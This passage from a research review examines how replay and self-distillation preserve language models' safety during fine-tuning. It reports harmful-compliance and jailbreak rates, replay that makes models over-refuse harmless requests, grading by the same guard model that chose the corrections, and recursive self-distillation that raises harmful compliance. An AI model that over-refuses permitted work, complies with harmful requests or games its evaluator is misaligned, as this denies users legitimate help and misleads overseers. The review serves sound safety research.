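Replay reduced the drop in IF-eval score from 40 points to 6, but the model also learned less about the documents. Distillation then recovered 4 of those 6 points. It also raised the document score from 36% to 41%, although this stage taught no new facts. Thinking Machines describe this as positive transfer between chat ability and knowledge. One plausible explanation is that the model had already learned the facts but was not answering questions about them properly.

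Replay alone did not fully preserve the original behaviour at any mixing ratio. Mixtures with at least 30% chat data kept most of the IF-eval score, but even training entirely on chat replay lowered it. When the learning rate decreased during training, the score eventually levelled off and partly recovered. With LoRA, the model learned less and still forgot.

These results come from one model and one private set of documents. Thinking Machines did not report distilling the model trained only on documents, so it is unclear whether the replay was necessary or whether distillation alone could have repaired the damage. IF-eval scores are also weak evidence about refusals.

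#### How well recovery works elsewhere

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tested the same recovery step on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it separately on chemistry questions, software tool calls and medical questions, then distilled from the original model on general prompts. The table shows its average on six general benchmarks, including IF-eval:

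| New task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 65.5 | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Tool calls | 65.5 | 56.0 | 63.7 |
| Medicine | 65.5 | 60.2 | 62.6 |

Recovery restored between 45% and 81% of the lost performance and changed accuracy on the new tasks by no more than 0.2 points. Instruction following was harder to restore than in the company-assistant experiment. Chemistry training lowered the IF-eval score from 74.3 to 35.3, and recovery raised it only to 52.9. These runs had no replay during fine-tuning, so more performance had been lost before the recovery step.

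Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, come closer to testing refusals. They deliberately damaged three chat models by training them on an ordinary task, such as writing SQL database queries, together with 1,500 harmful examples. To repair each model, they trained it on task examples and harmful prompts, using two frozen teachers. The original model supplied the target token probabilities for the harmful prompts, and the damaged model supplied them for the task so that the repaired model would keep its new skill.

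With SQL as the task and the normal chat template used for both the damage and the repair, the models gave these shares of harmful answers to 700 harmful prompts:

| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% |

SQL accuracy stayed within about two points of the damaged models' level. The repair made each model roughly as safe as it was originally, with the same weaknesses. When Guo and colleagues used a minimal template instead of the normal chat format, the original Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 18.6% of the prompts. The versions they repaired with that template did so for 19.3% to 28.3%, depending on which template the attack had used.

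Despite the paper's title, the teachers in its published algorithm score stored examples rather than new answers from the model being trained. This makes the method closer to replay with token probabilities than to on-policy distillation. Guo and colleagues match only the K most likely tokens at each position and combine the rest into a single probability, which also suggests a practical way to store the probabilities. With K = 20, a 500-token answer would need about 10,500 probabilities instead of more than 50 million.

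### Learning the new task on-policy

Recovery repairs damage after fine-tuning, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues try to prevent it by changing how the model learns the new task. They call their method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an abbreviation Yang and colleagues also use for a different method. Yang and colleagues have a frozen model rewrite each reference answer once, then train on the stored text. Shenfeld and colleagues have the model in training answer the task prompt without seeing the reference answer. A second copy of the model, the teacher, sees both the prompt and the reference answer, and the model in training learns to match the teacher's probability for each token.

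The reference answer makes the teacher much better at the task without changing its weights. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right tool call in 42% of cases without the reference and in 100% with it. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model's behaviour, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained directly on the references.

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the weights of the model in training. After each step,

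teacher ← (1 − α) × teacher + α × model

with α between 0.01 and 0.05. Keeping the teacher frozen gave stable but weaker results, because it did not benefit from what the model had learned. Using the latest model as its own teacher made training unstable.

On the three tasks in the recovery experiment, SDFT kept the general average at 64.5 or higher, compared with 65.5 before training. Models also learned more with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 70.2% on chemistry rather than 66.2%, but training took about four times as long. The method depends on in-context learning, and a 3B model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning. Models also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, which was given a text that they were not given.

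SDFT uses neither replay nor safety prompts. The general benchmarks did not measure refusals, so anyone fine-tuning with SDFT would still need a safety test and perhaps a replay set.

#### Where self-distillation fails

Later papers found that a teacher with extra information can do harm. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a close relative of SDFT whose teacher sees feedback on the model's attempts. After training on a coding task, however, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards the better ones.

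*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result when training a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in sequence. With a frozen teacher, SDPO raised the maths score from 32.71% to 56.42% in the first stage, but the score fell back to 34.38% by the end. Tool use finished at 9.93%, down from 48.90% before any training. With a fast-moving teacher, the model collapsed after the third stage and scored near zero. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

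Wang and colleagues explain the forgetting in terms of KL divergence. Many sets of answers could achieve the same success rate on a task, and one of them is closest to the original model. A teacher shown a solution also gives higher probability to that solution's style and formatting, so training towards the teacher causes more drift than the task requires. This problem should not arise when the original model scores answers to replay prompts with nothing added to its context, because the target is then the original behaviour, and matching it adds no drift.

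Reasoning models may be especially vulnerable. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), self-distillation from a teacher given extra information, such as the solution, lowered accuracy on competition maths by up to a relative 17% across five reasoning models. Ordinary on-policy distillation from a larger model helped, but giving that model the extra information reversed the gains. The trained models checked their work and backtracked less, probably because a teacher given the answer doesn't need to do either to reach it. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that SDFT raised a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%. Both findings may hold, since Kaur and colleagues saw the most harm on problems that need long reasoning.

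Most of these studies change several things at once. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, ran 1,200 experiments on two models to separate the effects of three of them: which copy writes the answers, how quickly the teacher is updated to follow the model being trained, and the direction of the KL divergence. The teacher's update speed had the largest effect on learning. Faster updates helped up to a point, which varied with the task, and did harm beyond it. This could explain why earlier papers disagreed about frozen teachers. The direction of the KL divergence affected forgetting in one model but not the other.

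The choice of which copy wrote the answers mattered mainly when the task contradicted what the model already knew, such as doing arithmetic in base 9 without being told the base had changed. On those tasks, the model learned much more from the teacher's answers and kept almost the same general ability either way. On most tasks, the model still learned the most from ordinary fine-tuning, but this usually caused more forgetting than self-distillation for the same amount of learning.

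Zuin and colleagues found that training on the model's own fresh answers did little by itself to prevent forgetting. When the teacher is frozen, the fine-tuner can collect its answers and token probabilities in advance, which is the same as stored replay with probabilities. Stored replay might therefore preserve nearly as much as the slower on-policy version. But the study trained on new tasks, not replay prompts, and its general benchmarks did not test refusals.

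## How closely the replay matches the original model

Replay can be called faithful if its examples resemble the developer's alignment data, if the fine-tuned model behaves as the original did, or if the fine-tuned model's harmful score stays low. A method can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a model that refuses every request has a harmful score of zero but doesn't behave like the original. A perfect copy of Mistral would still have Mistral's harmful score of 37.25. Similar data doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model on data extracted from OLMo 2, it followed precise instructions much less well than one trained on the real data.

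### Resembling the developer's data

Fang and colleagues divide the gap between the developer's data and the replay data into two parts. One is the prompt mismatch. The other is the answer mismatch, the difference between the answers the developer trained the model on and the answers the model actually gives. Let D(x) be the share of the developer's data that uses prompt x, and μ(y | x) the probability that the developer's answer to it is y. In the replay data, the prompt's share is D̂(x), and the original model gives answer y with probability p₀(y | x). Then

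KL(developer's data ‖ replay data) = KL(D ‖ D̂) + Σ D(x) × KL( μ(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x) )

The first term on the right is the prompt mismatch, and the second is the answer mismatch averaged over the developer's prompts. To prove this, write out the probability of a prompt and answer together in each dataset. The log of their ratio splits in two:

log [ D(x) μ(y | x) / ( D̂(x) p₀(y | x) ) ] = log [ D(x) / D̂(x) ] + log [ μ(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

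The KL divergence is the average of the left side over the developer's data. The first part on the right doesn't depend on the answer, so its average is KL(D ‖ D̂). For each prompt, the second part averages to the divergence between the two sets of answers, and averaging that divergence over the developer's prompts gives the second term.

This equation always holds, but it supports replay only if both terms are small. Fang and colleagues argue that each term is small, but both arguments are open to doubt.

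The prompt mismatch is very sensitive to gaps in coverage. If half of the developer's prompts are about weapons and half about fraud, replay prompts that are 80% weapons and 20% fraud give a mismatch of 0.22. The mismatch rises to 1.61 with 1% fraud and is infinite with no fraud. GR-SAP limits its generated prompts to 256 tokens, so a single longer prompt in the developer's data would make the mismatch infinite. Gaps are likely in practice, since even a million samples from OLMo 2 covered its training data unevenly. When the mismatch is infinite, the equation can't show that the replay data is a good substitute. The replay can still be useful, because a model trained to refuse one kind of request may also refuse others.

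Fang and colleagues' argument about the answer mismatch relies on the "strong representational power" of language models. But a model that could represent the developer's answers perfectly may not have learned to give them. Suppose Mistral's developer had trained it only on safe answers to prompts like those in the four test sets. Before fine-tuning, Mistral answered 37.25% of the test prompts unsafely. If we treat that rate as a probability, the answer mismatch would be at least −ln(1 − 0.3725), or about 0.47. The same calculation for OLMo 2 gives 0.006.

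OLMo 2 is also a favourable case because Fang and colleagues used a version that had completed only supervised fine-tuning, so its most recent training had taught it to reproduce the developer's answers. The full OLMo 2 recipe continues with preference training and reinforcement learning, which can move a model away from those answers. Most released chat models have gone through similar stages.

#### Measured similarity

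MAUVE, the similarity score mentioned earlier, converts texts to embeddings and compares how two collections are spread across clusters of similar texts. Fang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each dataset and compared them with OLMo 2's real safety data:

| Dataset | Prompts | Prompts and answers together |
|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | 0.252 | 0.249 |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 |
| Aegis | 0.316 | 0.219 |
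| GR-SAP | 0.455 | 0.646 |

GR-SAP is clearly the closest to the developer's data, and repeated measurements varied by less than 0.01. The public datasets' average similarity falls from 0.293 for prompts alone to 0.244 when answers are included, while GR-SAP's rises. OLMo 2's own answers therefore seem to keep much of the developer's style, which is good evidence for using them.

The conclusion that the prompt mismatch is "minimal" is harder to accept. The MAUVE score of 0.455 is less than half the maximum of 1, and it depends on an adjustable scaling factor. Fang and colleagues set this factor to 2, and a smaller value raises every score. They don't report how two random samples of the developer's own data would score against each other, which would have provided a baseline for the other scores.

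MAUVE also can't detect the problem that makes the KL divergence infinite. It compares each collection with blends of the two, and a blend contains every kind of text found in either, so the result is always finite. If the replay data lacked a rare type of prompt, the score might barely change.

The second column combines prompt mismatch and answer mismatch, because each embedding covers a prompt and its answer together. A more direct test of answer mismatch would give OLMo 2 the developer's prompts and calculate its average loss on the developer's answers. That loss equals the answer mismatch plus the entropy of the developer's answers, so the mismatch can't be larger than the loss. OLMo 2's data is public, so anyone could run this test.

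The scores also describe the raw examples, before any filtering or correction. Fang and colleagues chose the raw data so that these steps would not distort the comparison, but the fine-tuned models trained on the corrected data. If a model's examples needed many corrections, the raw and corrected data could differ considerably.

### The limit on safety loss

The argument that similar data keeps a model safe relies on a theorem from another paper, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies a model that minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on substitute safety data. It defines the safety gap G as the fine-tuned model's average loss on the developer's data minus the lowest loss any model could achieve. This equals the average KL divergence from the developer's answers to the fine-tuned model's.

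With the original model's answers as the substitute, and the constants from the proof written out, the limit is

G ≤ 2C/λ + 2C × |D − D̂| + 2C × E|μ − p₀| + E[ KL(μ ‖ p₀) ]

Here |D − D̂| is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of prompt probabilities, E is an average over the developer's prompts, and C is the largest loss the model can have on any answer. The first term shrinks as replay gets more weight. The second term depends on the prompt mismatch, and the last two depend on the answer mismatch.

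At the mixing ratio that GR-SAP uses, this limit is too loose to be informative. When r = 0.1, λ is 1/9 and the first term alone is 18C, but the safety gap can never exceed C because no loss exceeds C. The first term falls below C only when λ is greater than 2, which requires more than two thirds of the training examples to be replay.

The theorem also depends on assumptions that real fine-tuning doesn't meet:

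- The model's loss on every possible answer must be at most C. The printed assumption instead limits how high the log probability can be, which is trivially true because log probabilities are never positive. The proof needs a limit on how low it can be, and for long, unlikely answers C could be enormous.
- The model must be able to match the developer's answers, the replay answers and the task answers exactly.
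- Training must find the best possible weights for the combined loss. GR-SAP instead trains on several thousand examples at a low learning rate and then stops.

Even a tight limit would apply to the loss on the developer's data, not to the rate of harmful answers. A model could refuse harmful requests in different wording and have a large safety gap while remaining safe. The last term in the limit is also the original model's own safety gap, so the theorem can't explain why GR-SAP made models safer than they were before fine-tuning.

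The theorem is more useful as a guide to what should help, which is giving replay more weight and using prompts and answers closer to the originals. Chen and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general instruction dataset with answers from GPT-4, which stood in for the alignment data. They then fine-tuned it on new tasks with different substitutes for Orca. Two of these, Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT-4, have the same prompts, but GPT-4 wrote the answers only in the second. Alpaca-GPT-4 gave the smaller gap at every λ above zero, which is clean evidence that the source of the answers matters. Replaying Orca itself gave the smallest gap. But Orca covers tasks such as summarisation and reasoning, so the experiment measured forgetting in general and did not test refusals.

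A companion theorem bounds how much replay can hurt performance on the new task. The bound is λ times the total disagreement between the replay answers and the task answers on prompts that appear in both datasets, so it is zero if the datasets share no prompts. In the experiments, replay hurt performance least on a code-editing task that overlapped little with Orca.

### GR-SAP against the real alignment data

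Fine-tuning OLMo 2 with each kind of data provides more persuasive evidence. Its average harmful score was 0.95 without replay, 0.60 with the developer's real safety data and 0.50 with GR-SAP. The original model also scored 0.60, so fine-tuning with the real data left the score almost unchanged.

GR-SAP scored lower than the real data on all five tasks, where lower is better, but the average difference was one answer in a thousand. Repeated runs with the real data typically varied by about as much, so it is safer to conclude that the two performed equally well than that GR-SAP did better.

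Fang and colleagues suggest that GR-SAP has a slight lead over the real data because its corrected answers teach the model to handle difficult requests and its other answers are closer to what the model would naturally write. The corrections can't account for much of the lead, since GR-SAP's raw examples also did slightly better than the real data.

The test probably favoured replaying the real data. WildGuard and WildJailbreak, two of the three collections in OLMo 2's safety data, also supplied half of the test sets, so replaying the real data trained the model on the same kinds of prompts that the test used. GR-SAP matched the results of real-data replay without using those collections.

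However, OLMo 2 lost little safety when fine-tuned without replay, so the result doesn't show how GR-SAP would compare with the real data for a model that fine-tuning damages badly.

### Preserving behaviour or changing it

GR-SAP left the harmful scores of OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 fairly close to their original values, but it lowered Llama 3's from 3.73 to 0.58 and Mistral's from 37.25 to 13.68.

These scores imply that at least 23.57% of Mistral's answers switched from unsafe to safe, with the four test sets weighted equally. More answers may have changed, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

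Fang and colleagues present the change as an advantage because it means GR-SAP is "not strictly limited by the initial safety quality" of the model. They have a good practical case. Few people who fine-tune Mistral for a medical service would want it to keep answering a third of harmful prompts, and a method that repairs old weaknesses while preventing new ones avoids a separate round of safety training.

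But this improvement weakens the claim to preserve the developer's alignment, because GR-SAP relies on WildGuard, a model trained by someone else under its own policy, to identify what needs correcting. In one published example, Mistral generated a request for a passage ridiculing a specific person, then answered with a pompous insult aimed at "a certain Mr. Foolishman". Fang and colleagues don't say whether WildGuard flagged this answer. If it did, GR-SAP would have trained Mistral to refuse, although the target was plainly invented and Mistral's developer may have been happy to allow such answers.

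It also makes the experiments harder to interpret. If a model ends up safer than the original, the harmful score doesn't measure how much of its old behaviour survived. The fine-tuned Llama 3 may have kept all its good refusals and started refusing some harmful requests it used to answer. Or it may have become more inclined to refuse in general, which would also lower the score.

#### Grading with the same guard

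Because WildGuard both selected the answers to correct and graded the results, the training may have taught the models to produce answers that WildGuard in particular rates as safe. If 10 out of 100 answers are unsafe and correction eliminates only the 8 that WildGuard detects, the measured rate falls to zero while the true rate is still 2%. When WildGuard wrongly flags a good answer, replacing that answer also lowers the measured rate, but it makes the model less helpful and no safer.

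The gap between the two guards' scores for Mistral before fine-tuning means that WildGuard judged an answer unsafe when Llama Guard 3 did not in at least 13.65% of cases. Some of Mistral's 23.57-point improvement may have come from changes to these disputed answers. Fang and colleagues chose WildGuard partly because earlier work had found it more reliable, but that doesn't show which guard was right about these answers.

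### Over-refusal before and after replay

Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, so the best evidence on it comes from a study of a different replay method. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: code generation, German summarisation and science questions. It added the same 500 replay examples to each task's 5,000 examples. The replay examples, all from WildJailbreak, were 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers.

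They compared two ways of training on these examples. The first used the ordinary loss on the answers supplied with the dataset. The second trained the model to match the original's logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities, at each position in the same answers. This table shows the results averaged over three task orders:

| Model and test | Original | No replay | Supplied answers | Original's logits | Both |
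|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmful requests answered | 52.1% | 69.6% | 1.0% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Mistral, harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 4.8% | 2.8% | 28.0% | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| Mistral, harmless requests refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | 13.0% | 3.9% | 66.4% | 18.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3, harmful requests answered | 5.8% | 38.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3, harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 4.8% | 3.5% | 24.9% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
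| Llama 3, harmless requests refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | 72.4% | 11.1% | 77.2% | 74.9% | 72.3% |

Training on the supplied answers nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it made Mistral refuse two thirds of the difficult harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Matching the logits kept both models close to their originals, so Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests and Llama 3 still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that retaining a model's behaviour and making the model less harmful are separate objectives.

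The increase in refusals is surprising because the supplied answers didn't contradict the original model. The researchers had kept only harmful prompts that the original refused and harmless ones that it answered. Yet training on someone else's refusals of those harmful prompts made the model refuse many other requests.

Accuracy on the new tasks did not reveal this. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method tested. GR-SAP's small effect on task accuracy is therefore not evidence that its models continued to help users.

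It is unclear where GR-SAP would fall in this table. Like logit matching, it uses the original model's behaviour as the target for most prompts, but it trains on text, and up to half of that text is corrected refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored the original model's own answers while selecting their prompts but did not train on them, so their results lack the comparison closest to GR-SAP.

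The models also differed internally. Earlier research had found that a chat model's refusals depend heavily on one direction in its activations, which researchers can estimate by comparing the activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing that direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama 3 and 71% in the model trained by logit matching, but only 6% in the model trained on supplied answers. Both fine-tuned models had refused nearly all the harmful prompts in this test before the removal. The model trained on supplied answers apparently relied on a different internal mechanism, although the researchers may have needed to look at a different layer, since they examined only one per model.

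#### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Other studies support the link between training on refusals and over-refusal. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers trained models on harmful prompts paired with refusals by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but models refused over 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. During the early and middle parts of training, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused ordinary requests about 10% of the time.

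The paper attributes this to overlap between training updates. A weight change that makes the model refuse a harmful prompt also affects its answers to similar prompts, and by the paper's measure, harmful and merely alarming prompts are very similar throughout training.

If that explanation is right, harmless examples should help most when they resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested this by mixing different harmless data into safety training. About 22,000 everyday examples from Alpaca still left strong over-refusal, while 248 harmless examples built around phrases from the harmful prompts gave a much better balance. The maths and medical questions in the GR-SAP experiments resemble harmful requests even less than Alpaca does, so they probably offer little protection against over-refusal.

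The proportion of harmless examples in the replay set also matters. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised it from 30% to 50%, Mistral's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 1 to 6 points. They tested this on only two task orders, using the method that combines supplied answers and logits.

A model that refuses many harmless requests after replay may have refused them before fine-tuning too. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on task data that was 10% harmful. Models that replayed stored logits refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper doesn't give the model's refusal rate before this fine-tuning, so replay could have caused the refusals or preserved them from the safety training.

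### Comparisons still missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how self-generated safety replay affects over-refusal relative to the untouched original model. Lee and colleagues made that comparison for ThinkSafe, but ThinkSafe repairs a model's safety without teaching it a new task. There also seem to be no before-and-after comparisons of tone or multi-turn conversations. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado left multi-turn attacks to future work and used automated judges without checking the labels by hand.

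No one seems to have reported how often the original and replay-trained models agree on individual prompts, which would be the most direct measure of preserved behaviour. Suppose that each model answers 40 out of 1,000 harmful prompts unsafely. Both would have a harmful score of 4%, whether they failed on the same 40 prompts or on two completely different sets of 40. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have released individual prompts, answers and judge labels from their evaluations, so someone could probably calculate the agreement for their models without new training.

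## How errors and drift carry forward

Replay can carry the original model's mistakes into the fine-tuned one, and training can add new ones. If people fine-tune that model again, the mistakes may build up. A model can also pass on traits that don't show in the text it writes.

### Inherited errors

If 8% of the replay answers are unsafe and nobody corrects them, the training loss gives them the same weight as the refusals. At best, replay then returns the fine-tuned model to an 8% error rate.

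The model may get worse on some individual prompts. If the original model complies with a certain request 8% of the time, and the one answer that the fine-tuner stores happens to be compliant, several passes over that answer could teach the model to comply almost every time. The average compliance rate would barely change, because the model would refuse most other prompts more consistently. Sampling several answers to each prompt or storing token probabilities reduces this risk.

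Replay also can't restore behaviour the model never learned. If the original model doesn't recognise a new type of fraud, its answers about that fraud contain no refusals to preserve. The answers also reflect the developer's policy at the time of release. If the developer's guidelines later change, a fixed dataset keeps training the model to follow the old ones, a problem that Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) call "specification staleness" in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

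The same Google DeepMind researchers also tested a partial remedy for inherited errors, bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues had introduced to reduce biases in models' answers. For each model, Irpan and colleagues collected 830 to 1,330 jailbreak prompts that it answered despite refusing the same requests in plain words. They trained it to respond to these prompts as it had to the plain requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of jailbreaks in one test set, ClearHarm, fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests that the model answered on XSTest, which tests requests that look harmful, also fell, from 89.5% to 77.9%. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce this side effect.

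A fine-tuner could build replay examples the same way for attacks that the original model handles badly. The method only works if the model gets the plain request right, and Irpan and colleagues warn that it could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. If the model gets the plain request wrong, the correction has to come from another source, such as a guard model and an instruction to refuse.

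### Drift within one run

Stored answers come from the original model, and the model in training moves away from it with every update. Thinking Machines found that this drift can do harm even with no new task to learn. They had Qwen3-32B answer the Tulu 3 prompts at a temperature of 1, which leaves its token probabilities unchanged, then fine-tuned it on those answers. The KL divergence from the original model was zero at the start, so training should have changed nothing on average, but the model's IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate they tried. They show the size of the drop only in a chart. Lowering the learning rate during the run kept the score from falling indefinitely, but the score did not return to its original level.

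Their tentative explanation is that the divergence is zero only on average, while each update uses a small batch. If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.9 and trains on batches of ten of its own answers to it, 39% of batches will contain exactly nine refusals. Another 35% will contain ten, which pushes the model towards refusing more often, and the rest will push it towards refusing less. After the first such update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, so the remaining data is slightly off-policy. The mismatch can grow over a long answer, because one unusual token early on leads to text that the stored answers don't cover.

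Stored probabilities avoid this noise at the start of training. Training on a single stored answer nearly always changes the weights, even if the changes would cancel out over infinitely many answers. When the fine-tuner matches the original model's full probabilities, the gradient at every token is exactly zero while the two models are identical. On-policy distillation has the same advantage, because every token also scores zero while the models are identical. This may be one reason Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's models stayed so close to the originals when trained on logits.

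The noise matters less when the alternative is training on new data with no replay. In the company-assistant experiment, stored answers prevented far more damage to the IF-eval score than they could have caused. Training on self-generated answers may not reduce safety either. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, each on 20 of its own safe answers to harmful prompts. Both models then complied with slightly fewer harmful requests.

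#### Fresh and outdated answers

Irpan and colleagues compared a model's own answers with answers from older models. The model's own answers, which they call fresh, are much like stored replay because the model generates them once before training and then trains on them for a single pass.

Their clearest result comes from training against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They added a user's mistaken opinion to multiple-choice questions and trained the model to answer as if the opinion weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 89.1% on MMLU when trained on its own answers, close to its original 90.3%. When trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, it scored 66.4% and became more sycophantic than before training.

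The jailbreak experiments used answers from the previous generation of the same model family, with mixed results:

| Model | Source of answers | Successful jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Itself | 33.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 2 | 3.9% | 81.9% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Itself | 11.0% | 89.4% | 82.7% |
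| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 | 6.1% | 69.9% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Itself | 2.9% | 73.1% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 87.5% | 84.9% |

The older model's answers made both Gemma models refuse harmful and harmless requests more often, and made Gemini refuse them less often. MMLU scores were slightly lower with the older answers in every case. Outdated answers therefore seem to do serious damage mainly when they come from a much weaker model. These experiments provide little evidence about answers that the same model wrote a few hundred training steps earlier, which are much closer to what it would write now.

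#### Limiting the drift

A fine-tuner can limit drift by training briefly at a low learning rate, storing probabilities, running on-policy distillation afterwards, or averaging the new weights with the old ones. Wang and colleagues tried averaging on a model whose score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had dropped from 62.94 to 58.72 after self-distillation on maths. An equal mix of the weights from before and after training scored 62.25 but lost some of the gain in maths. They did not test refusals.

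Using replacement answers written by the model in training as the new target would be a mistake. The data would be on-policy again, but it would also reflect any drift that had already happened.

### Drift over repeated rounds

The same mistake is easy to make over several rounds of fine-tuning. If each new model generates the replay data for the next round, its errors become part of the behaviour that the next round is meant to preserve.

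Suppose the original model answers 8% of harmful requests unsafely, and each round adds one percentage point when the latest model writes the replay data. After ten rounds, the rate is 18%. If the original model writes the replay data every time, each round pulls the model back towards 8%, and the rate might stay near 9%. These numbers are illustrative, and real errors could level off or accelerate.

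The original model can't write replay data for skills that only later versions learned. SSR solves this by having the latest model, which has just learned the task, rewrite the answers in the base model's synthetic examples. Huang and colleagues then keep each set of examples unchanged in later rounds, so its answers date from before later training could erode the skill. After learning ten tasks in sequence, Llama-2-7b averaged 63.23 with SSR, 61.49 when it replayed a tenth of the real data, and 17.33 with no replay. Training on all ten tasks together gave 64.69. With SSR, scores on the earlier tasks fell by an average of only 1.56 points from their level right after the model learned them.

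The same approach should work for safety. The original model generates the safety examples once, the fine-tuner reuses them in every round, and later models generate examples only of what they have newly learned.

#### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when each generation of models trains on text from the one before, rare content disappears first and quality eventually breaks down, a process known as model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

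Rare content can disappear from replay prompts by chance. Suppose that 0.5% of the prompts a model generates are about a certain topic, that each round uses 500 generated prompts, and that each new model reproduces exactly the proportions it trained on. Under these assumptions, a topic that goes missing cannot return, and the chance that it is missing is 8% after one round and about 65% after ten.

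*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if the synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified case where a model is just a number, and each new dataset equals the latest model plus a random error with variance v. If every model trains only on the newest dataset, the errors add up, and their variance after n rounds is

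n × v

If every model instead averages all the datasets so far, the newest error counts for only 1/n of the total, and the variance is

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the variance is 10v with replacement and 1.55v with accumulation. However many rounds follow, it never exceeds 1.65v with accumulation.

Replay differs from both experiments because generated text is usually a small share of the training data. At a mixing ratio of 0.1, the other 90% comes from the new task, so ten rounds of replay are unlikely to ruin a model's general command of language. But the new task's data may contain no refusals. Replay then supplies all of the safety examples, and the risk of losing rare content applies to them in full.

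Keeping the original model's examples in every round should limit this loss, as keeping real data does in the collapse experiments. But the original model's answers already contain errors, so they can only keep later models close to the original's behaviour, not to the behaviour its developer intended.

#### Safety over many rounds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether repeated self-training makes a model less safe. They used 20 harmful prompts that their models initially answered safely. A teacher model received each prompt with a short, harmless cue added, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The model in training received the prompt without the cue and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. After every update, the new model became the teacher.

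They then measured how often the models complied with the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which had appeared in training. When the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B after only four to six passes over the 20 prompts. Scores on school maths and instruction following did not fall, so ordinary capability tests would not have revealed the problem. Across six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B, the larger ones generally lost more safety.

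When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher throughout, compliance did not rise. This is the best available evidence for always generating replay data with the original model. They suspect that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that the shift grows when the changed model becomes the teacher. That can't be the whole explanation, because the cues themselves initially left compliance unchanged or lowered it.

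The experiment is harsher than repeated replay would be. The teacher changed after every answer rather than after a full round of fine-tuning, and the results come from the point in training when the models were most compliant on a separate set of prompts. Compliance also depended on the text given to the teacher. With the cue "Do not help with my request", which resembles the instruction to refuse in GR-SAP and ThinkSafe, compliance fell or stayed about the same. But feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals still raised Qwen3 14B's compliance to as much as 64%.

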